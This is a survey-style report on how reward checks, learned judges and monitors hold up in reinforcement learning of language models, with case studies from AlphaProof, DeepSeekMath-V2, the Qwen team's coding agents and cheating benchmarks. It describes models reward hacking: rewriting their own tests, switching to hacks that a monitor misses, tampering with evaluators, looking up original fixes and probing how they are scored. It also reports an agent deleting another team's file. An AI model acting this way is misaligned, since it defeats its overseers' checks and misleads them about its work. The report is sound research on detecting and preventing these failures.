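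Refitting the scorer on test results kept the true score about six times as high as with the frozen scorer, and used about a tenth as many test runs as the fourth run. The policy trained on the frozen scorer ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens, while the one trained on the refitted scorer still wrote programs of ordinary length. Refitting on the judge's labels also prevented much of the damage, although it partly replaced one proxy with another, since the labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

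The frozen run also supports early stopping. Its best true score, 0.617, was well above the final score of the run that used test results as the reward. Part of that difference is chance, because the peak was picked from a noisy curve, and all four runs ended below their peaks. But the proxy score did not show when to stop. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the scorer's error on newly labelled programs would warn of over-optimisation, but over 15 refits its correlation with the gap between proxy and true scores was only 0.06. Every run included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent over-optimisation in the frozen run.

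Each condition had only one run, with a small policy and a deliberately weak scorer. The scorer's weakness probably sped up the collapse and increased the benefit of refitting. The scores come from training outputs, not held-out tasks.

The choice of which outputs to label can matter more than the number of new labels. In Reddy M and Karmakar's larger synthetic programming task, 300 new labels on the programs the scorer ranked highest improved its choices more than 3,000 on random programs. Selection returns the top-ranked programs, so errors in scoring them do the most harm. Labelling the programs on which several scorers disagreed was hardly better than labelling at random. But labelling the top-ranked programs had no advantage when one scorer had to cover many different problems with human-written programs, and Reddy M and Karmakar could not explain why.

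They also warn against correcting only a judge's average error. Their weaker Claude judge tended to score programs too low, so they fitted a curve that converts its scores into expected test results. This cut the average error on new problems by 30%, but such a curve cannot reorder the programs, so best-of-N chooses no better. It also raised the scores of programs the judge had already overrated. The average excess for the most overrated program on each problem grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

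Showing the judge a record of its past mistakes made it less accurate. A small model that combined the judge's score with features of the code cut the error on selected programs from 0.35 to 0.15, but it did not choose better programs on new problems.

### One proof check for a group of answers

A check that takes a lot of compute can still guide training if developers use it sparingly. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. Software translates the problem and this answer into a formal statement and searches for a Lean proof. If it finds one, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Each set of eight responses therefore needs only one proof check.

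The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Policy | Majority vote as reward | Language-model judge | Proof check | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

This check is far from exact even with Lean, because the software can mistranslate the problem. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. It also missed 12% of correct answers.

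When the search finds no proof, the policy would learn nothing from equal rewards, so Chen and colleagues use another signal. They slightly penalise the majority answer and reward each other answer according to how many of the remaining responses agree with it. If four responses give the majority answer, two give a second answer, and two give isolated answers, then after the usual scaling each response with the second answer gets a training weight of about +1.5, each isolated answer gets −1.4, and the majority answer gets almost zero. The policy therefore moves towards an unproved runner-up. If the four minority answers all differ, scaling magnifies the small penalty, and the majority answer gets −1 even if it was correct but hard to prove.

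Giving no reward in these cases lowered the averages by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the fallback seems to help a little. But another comparison gives reason to doubt differences of this size. From the paper's description, rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof search fails should be the same as always rewarding the majority answer. Yet two of the three policies scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower than they did with plain majority voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to reinforcing a false consensus, but plain majority voting does that too, so details of the setup or variation between runs probably contributed.

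In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labelling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random.

### Stronger and harder-to-fool checks

Small language models make poor verifiers partly because they are bad at arithmetic. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found in *T1* that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became much worse at checking a sum of three-digit numbers as the sum grew longer. Letting the model write and run code removed most of the decline. Their method therefore has the small model write a program to check each solution's calculations, discards the solutions that fail, and uses a learned scorer to choose among the rest.

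If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both to accept a solution multiplies their acceptance rates. Suppose the scorer, used as an accept-or-reject check, accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the code check accepts 95% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Together they accept 85.5% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, this raises the highest accuracy that resampling can reach from 69% with the scorer alone to 81%. The rule-first hybrid described earlier does the reverse, because its second check can accept answers that the first rejected.

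When Kang and colleagues tested 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with the code check did better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. A critique of one solution took about 4,400 tokens and the code check about 600, so adding the check increased the tokens used for verification by only 14%. The check helped mainly in algebra, number theory and counting, on problems of medium difficulty. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems. The later scorer also cannot recover a correct solution that the code check has rejected. The tests covered only selection, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with the code check would learn to write solutions that pass it.

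A more accurate verifier often improves training less than its test scores suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved results by only 0.8 points when used as the reward. In another experiment in their survey, the best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. One team in the survey found responses without content that their judge accepted, and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found tokens that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers probably have to keep training the judge as policies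 find new tricks.

Repairing programmatic checks can take little work if most of the faults are in a few of them. Fixing the 18 worst MBPP test suites removed about half of the reward that went to wrong programs. Hardening the graders for a set of agent tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how often agents completed the tasks. Another automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60. The isomorphic check, which stopped models from listing labels, is also a repair of this kind, but each such repair blocks only the shortcut its designer had in mind.

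### When verification is worth its compute

Compute spent on verification could instead be used to generate more solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with a verifier that writes critiques, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. With the same number of solutions, the verifier was much more accurate. But when they counted the compute for the critiques, the verifier needed about eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It needed 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is only about five more correct answers on 128 problems.

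Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification becomes worthwhile once more votes no longer help. Verification also helped more on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30%. The same general pattern held for Qwen models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a model that reasons at length.

A developer who uses the verifier must divide the budget between solutions and critiques. Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws for how both should grow with the budget, and found that the exponent for the number of solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for the number of critiques per solution. With ten times the budget, a developer would generate roughly four to five times as many solutions and two to two and a half times as many critiques of each.

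### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a check's true positive rate t and false positive rate f can adjust its rewards so that random errors cancel out on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reward r with (r − f)/J, where J is Youden's index, t − f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an accepted answer receives 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. Correct answers then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect check.

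The usual training algorithm cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's average reward removes f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either omit the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that exact rewards would have. If they omit the division and use the same error rates for every problem, the correction only multiplies every training weight by 1/J. This has the same effect as taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing the error rates.

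To estimate the rates of real reward models, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. With AceMath-7B-RM as the reward, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points on mathematics problems, and two policies gained 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming tasks.

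Removing errors may not explain all of these gains. When the team added errors to an exact check and then corrected for them in training, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained on exact rewards. The team also argues that correcting the rewards should change nothing if the ordinary division by the standard deviation is kept, yet when they tested this, one result fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Variation between runs may therefore be as large as many of the reported gains.

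A method by Cai, Wang and colleagues needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that, when the check wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the rule checker alone.

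Neither correction can remove an exploit, because both treat all accepted answers alike. Suppose the check always accepts wrong answers that contain some phrase. After El Mansouri's correction, each such answer gets a reward of 1.125, while correct answers still average 1 because the check sometimes rejects them, so the policy still does best by writing the phrase. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable error. Cai's method failed when the answer keys contained the model's own common mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

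### Penalising detected hacks, or confining what they teach

A developer can add a monitor, a program or language model that checks outputs for reward hacking, instead of repairing the reward. The simplest response to a flagged output is to reduce its reward. Suppose passing earns 1, an honest failure or a flagged output earns 0, and the monitor flags a random 90% of hacks. A hack then earns 0.1 on average, so the policy still gains by hacking on problems it cannot solve. Setting the reward for flagged outputs below about −0.11 removes this incentive.

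No penalty, however large, prevents a kind of hack that the monitor always misses. The reward is the original check's verdict minus the monitor's penalty, so it is highest for correct answers and for hacks that the monitor misses. The monitor is a second proxy, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors too. Screening, which leaves flagged outputs out of training, has the same weakness because unflagged hacks still earn the full reward.

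Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can lead a model to use hacks the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B in October 2026, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value and return both a solution and the function that tests it, so it could rewrite its own test. The monitor caught every test rewritten to pass trivially but nothing else. Without a monitor, the model learned to submit trivial tests most of the time. With a penalty, it stopped doing so, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the rule that each number may be used only once, and a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. The size of the penalty made little difference.

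The same paper proposes GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged. Most of the team works at the research programme MATS, and one member is at Anthropic. GRAFT freezes the original network and adds two sets of neurons, a permanent set and a disposable set that the developer deletes after training. Both are active while the model attempts the main task. Unflagged attempts update both sets, but flagged attempts update only the disposable set, at double strength. Meanwhile, the permanent set also trains alone on a separate task without loopholes, in this case ordinary programming problems.

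Before deletion, the model submitted trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly hacked at all, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model in a version of the task without loopholes. When flagged and unflagged attempts updated both sets in the same way, deleting one set still left hacking on about 22% of attempts. The hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, probably because trivial tests already earned the full reward and other hacks couldn't earn more.

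GRAFT also worked in six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model earned extra reward for inserting words such as "actually" or "indeed" into its answers, and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty on flagged outputs taught the model to write "indeed" every time. GRAFT avoided such behaviour in all six environments, although here the set to keep also trained with this kind of penalty.

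Ward and colleagues report that models trained with GRAFT often do worse at the intended task than those trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. If the full model produces only hacks, it has no correct attempts to learn from. Performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy environments when the researchers did not separately train the neurons to be kept. The method also requires visible and invisible hacks to have something in common, and a monitor that catches at least some hacks. The monitors in these reinforcement-learning tests were simple rules, and the researchers chose environments in which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

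In a larger test, the team trained Qwen3-32B on existing records of agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacking, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of the 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. This was a single run of supervised training, in which the model imitates fixed examples and cannot search for new hacks.

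A monitor can also use the model's internal activations. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, and did so on 99.9% of attempts while solving only 1.2% of the problems. Giving less training weight to attempts whose activations matched a pattern associated with shortcuts cut hacking to 24.9% and raised the solve rate to 12.0%. The study covered only one kind of exploit.

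| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in training | Exploitable errors of learned judges | Policies still collapsed |
| Refitting a scorer on test results | Systematic errors of a weak scorer | True score of 0.397 instead of 0.063 |
| One proof check per group | Wrong majority answers | Within about 0.3 points of training on an answer key |
| Code check before a learned scorer | Calculation mistakes, in selection only | 1B verifier beat an 8B verifier |
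| Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks | Responses without content | No collapses, but new tricks still worked |
| Correcting for error rates | Random errors and real reward models | Gains of 0.1 to 6.7 points, untested on exploits |
| Penalising flagged hacks | Hacks that a monitor always misses | Undetected hacks on about 26% of attempts |
| GRAFT | Hacks that a monitor always misses | Almost no hacking, sometimes with worse task performance |

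## What deployed systems show

Researchers tested most of these remedies on small policies. AI companies train much larger systems, which can show whether the same problems arise at that scale. But a company usually changes many things at once and doesn't train a second version that differs only in the verifier. A good result therefore shows that the verifier was good enough for that system, but not whether another would have done better or worse.

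### A company that changed its mind

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, explains why the company rewarded reasoning tasks with rules, such as answer matching, instead of neural reward models. DeepSeek had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes extra compute and complicates the process. It still used learned reward models for general requests that no rule could check.

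Answer matching is of little use for proofs, which often have no final answer to match. Developers can instead have a system write proofs in a formal language that a program can check, or train a neural network to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind took the first approach with AlphaProof. By November 2025, DeepSeek had taken the second with DeepSeekMath-V2, using a neural network's grades as the reward.

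### AlphaProof: a proof kernel as the reward

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a Lean proof and suggests tactics, which are small programs that move the proof forward by a step. It also estimates how many tactics the proof still needs. A tree search uses both outputs to choose what to try next. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. Lean determines whether a proof is complete.

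AlphaProof therefore relies on a learned scorer too. A bad estimate can waste search time or cause the system to miss a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept a wrong one.

The AlphaProof team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people. Reinforcement learning needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation matters much less here than a mistake in an answer key, which would reward wrong answers. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and the network can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated one.

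This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. After training, more search kept improving results, as the earlier calculations predict for a check with no false positives. Increasing search compute from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the share of problems solved by over 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. Training further on variants of each unsolved problem, using up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem, added another 15 points. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computation.

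### DeepSeekMath-V2: a learned grader with a second model checking it

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The team trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

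A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. The team therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well, trained a meta-verifier on those scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted proof scores stayed the same. Since the same meta-verifier was used in the reward and to measure the improvement, part of the rise may be over-optimisation.

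The proof generator also has to assess its own proof. If the verifier gives the proof a score s, the generator predicts a score s′, and the meta-verifier rates the self-assessment m, the reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

When the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator receives 0.24 for an honest and well-argued self-assessment and nothing for calling the proof complete. It is therefore rewarded for admitting any fault that the verifier will find. But a wrong proof that the verifier accepts receives 0.76, plus up to 0.24 if the self-assessment also calls it correct, so the self-assessment does not protect against errors that the verifier misses.

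The team's main protection was to retrain the verifier between rounds on the generator's new proofs. For each proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and meta-verification tested the faults they reported. A proof got a score of 1 only if no analysis found a real fault. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts in spot checks, but give no figures.

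Repeated calls are more useful under this rule than under a majority vote. If a single analysis detects a certain fault 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, whereas a majority vote would almost always accept the proof. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of fault, proofs with only that kind of fault get the label "correct" and become training data.

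For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and used the criticisms to write better proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

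All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and for the others the system usually identified a real fault in its own proof. The verifier's highest scores thus remained reliable under heavy search, unlike those of the weak scorers in earlier experiments. But the sample is small, and even if every proof that passed all 64 was correct, 20 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

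Some of the other results are less informative because the system's own verifier did the grading. These include a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, and the improvement from repeated revision on problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. A policy trained on the verifier could do well on both even if it had only learned to write proofs that this verifier scores highly.

### Why the two systems cannot settle the question

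DeepSeekMath-V2 got the higher medal, but in a different year's contest and with a different base model, search method and amount of compute. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, is a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues note that it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. This makes it hard to argue that either kind of check is essential at that level, but it doesn't show which one achieves more for the same effort.

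A direct comparison of learned verifiers and programmatic checks would require training the same model on the same problems with each, then having mathematicians grade the results blind. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) used Lean to reward both whole proofs and single tactics, and improved results on two benchmarks. It did not include a comparison with learned process verifiers, because the large annotated datasets they require do not yet exist for Lean. The closest comparison is the JURY-RL experiment, in which a proof check did slightly better than a language-model judge, but with small policies and on problems with final answers.

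### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

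About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the Xena Project confirms that the three that were withdrawn did not. This is consistent with formal checking keeping errors out, but it is very weak evidence, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake. If Lean code made no difference and the mistake was equally likely to occur in any manuscript, there would still be about a 55% chance of it occurring in one without code.

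The manuscripts with and without code may also differ in other ways, such as subject. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about the algebraicity of Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. According to the Xena Project, just stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions. Subjects this hard to formalise could also be ones where the model makes more mistakes.

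Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so Lean has not checked the main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For many of the other manuscripts, nobody had yet compiled the code or systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones, although the Xena Project expected no failures.

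Mathematicians could estimate the benefit of the code by reading random samples from both groups of papers, matched by subject. Counting withdrawals would be less informative, because the count mostly reflects which papers careful readers happened to read first.

### Rewards for coding agents

Software rarely has a specification as complete as a formal theorem statement. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, assesses rewards for coding agents by three criteria:

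- scalability: whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training
- faithfulness: how much of the user's intent the signal reflects
- robustness: whether it stays accurate on varied and adversarial outputs as the policy gets stronger.

The team argues that most checks meet only two of three criteria: scalability, faithfulness to the intent, and robustness to exploitation. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the intended behaviour. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

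The team's own results suggest that test suites are less robust than this. The team trained a Qwen model to repair software, using tests as the reward, once with a monitor and once without. The monitor read each attempt's full record of commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

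| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, flagged for a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

This is a controlled comparison, which is rare for a large company's system. A developer who saw only the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it used a shortcut in over 40% of the tests it passed.

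The 0.6% is probably too low, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts. In the GRAFT experiments, a similar penalty led a model to switch to hacks that its monitor missed. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor. The paper's main conclusion is that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, so the verifier has to be updated along with it. That is plausible, but the team did not train a model with a fixed monitor for comparison, so it cannot say how much the updates contributed.

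Other figures in the paper are only correlations. In one set of training attempts, agents that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time and agents that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team infers that its earlier security measures had made tampering less rewarding, but agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing, which would also produce a low pass rate.

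Tests cannot measure how a web page looks, so the team used language-model judges with a checklist. Two judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905. But they matched people's choices in only 34% to 41% of about 15,700 comparisons between individual pages, and the judge with the higher rank correlation matched them less often. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. Training rewards individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well may still be a poor source of rewards.

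Policies trained with judges that were given only code and static screenshots learned to write longer and longer code. Training with a judge that was shown the page being operated in a browser avoided this and produced better pages. This interactive judge is still a learned verifier, but its input includes what the page does, and extra code alone doesn't improve that.

The team, which calls users the most faithful verifiers, trained a model on their reactions to a coding assistant. Users seldom give a clear verdict, so a learned verifier still had to interpret their replies. This verifier, a language model, classified 76.6% of the replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Training on these labels raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

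An AI agent graded entire software projects. Early versions often judged the code without running it, excused failed tests, or fixed bugs before grading. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from 58%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 60%. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 projects that the agent had rated highly scored 23.5, while one fine-tuned on a random sample of the same size scored 21.6. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 projects gave 24.8, so with enough compute the developers did slightly better without the grader.

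A patch can also pass every test without cheating and still be bad, for instance because it hides a symptom and leaves the cause in place. A pass-or-fail reward gives such a patch the same score as a proper repair, and the Qwen team leaves designing rewards that distinguish the two to future work.

### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan has tested 20 models for cheating on ordinary agent tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures for four models from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same tests.

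| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a verifier. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

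The differences are too large to be due to chance, and models from the same company differ almost as much as models from different ones. But the cause can't be determined from the figures. A low rate could come from better checks during training, from penalties for detected cheating, or from a tendency to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Only the developers could separate these explanations, by training models that differ in only one of these factors.

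Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions and the threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under the stricter prompts. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3% of the logs, so results also depend on who does the audit and how.

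Such tasks usually have a very exact check, which compares the submitted string with the correct one. The cheating models had submitted correct strings, so by its own specification the check made no mistake. Its designers wanted evidence of skill, though, and a string contains no information about how the model obtained it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations also tried to learn how they were being scored, as Gans and Holden (2026) recount in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*

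### Whether strong learned graders are good enough

Supporters of learned graders can now point to a system that won contest medals with a neural network as its reward, and to coding agents that cheated programmatic checks. On this view, DeepSeek was cautious about learned graders in January 2025 because the reward models of the time were weak, and a strong grader that is continually retrained is at least as safe as a test suite.

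The test suites and string comparisons failed mostly because they examined only the final result, while the agent could take any route to it. A learned grader given only the final patch would often have missed the same shortcuts. The Qwen team's monitor worked because it read the record of how the agent had produced the patch. A proof kernel doesn't have this problem because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the system found it, though the kernel can still have bugs and the formal statement can still be wrong. Whether a check is a program or a network may therefore matter less than how much of the relevant evidence it examines and whether the policy can tamper with that evidence.

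DeepSeekMath-V2 is evidence that a learned grader can withstand a lot of optimisation, but its developers took precautions that many others do not. They started from expert labels, checked the grader with another model, retrained it on the policy's latest proofs, and had mathematicians grade the final results. They also chose a task on which experts largely agree about what is correct. In controlled experiments with fixed judges on more open-ended tasks, optimisation produced invented policies and padded medical answers, and these problems did not show up in the judges' own scores. Companies also have more reason to publish successful training runs than ones that collapsed, so published systems probably make learned graders look more reliable than they are.

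Exact checks have another advantage when there is a lot of work to check. Mathematicians could grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of 24 contest problems by hand, but they cannot quickly do the same for 722 research papers. A complete formal proof of a paper's main theorem saves them most of that reading, while a learned grader's approval does so only if they trust the grader.
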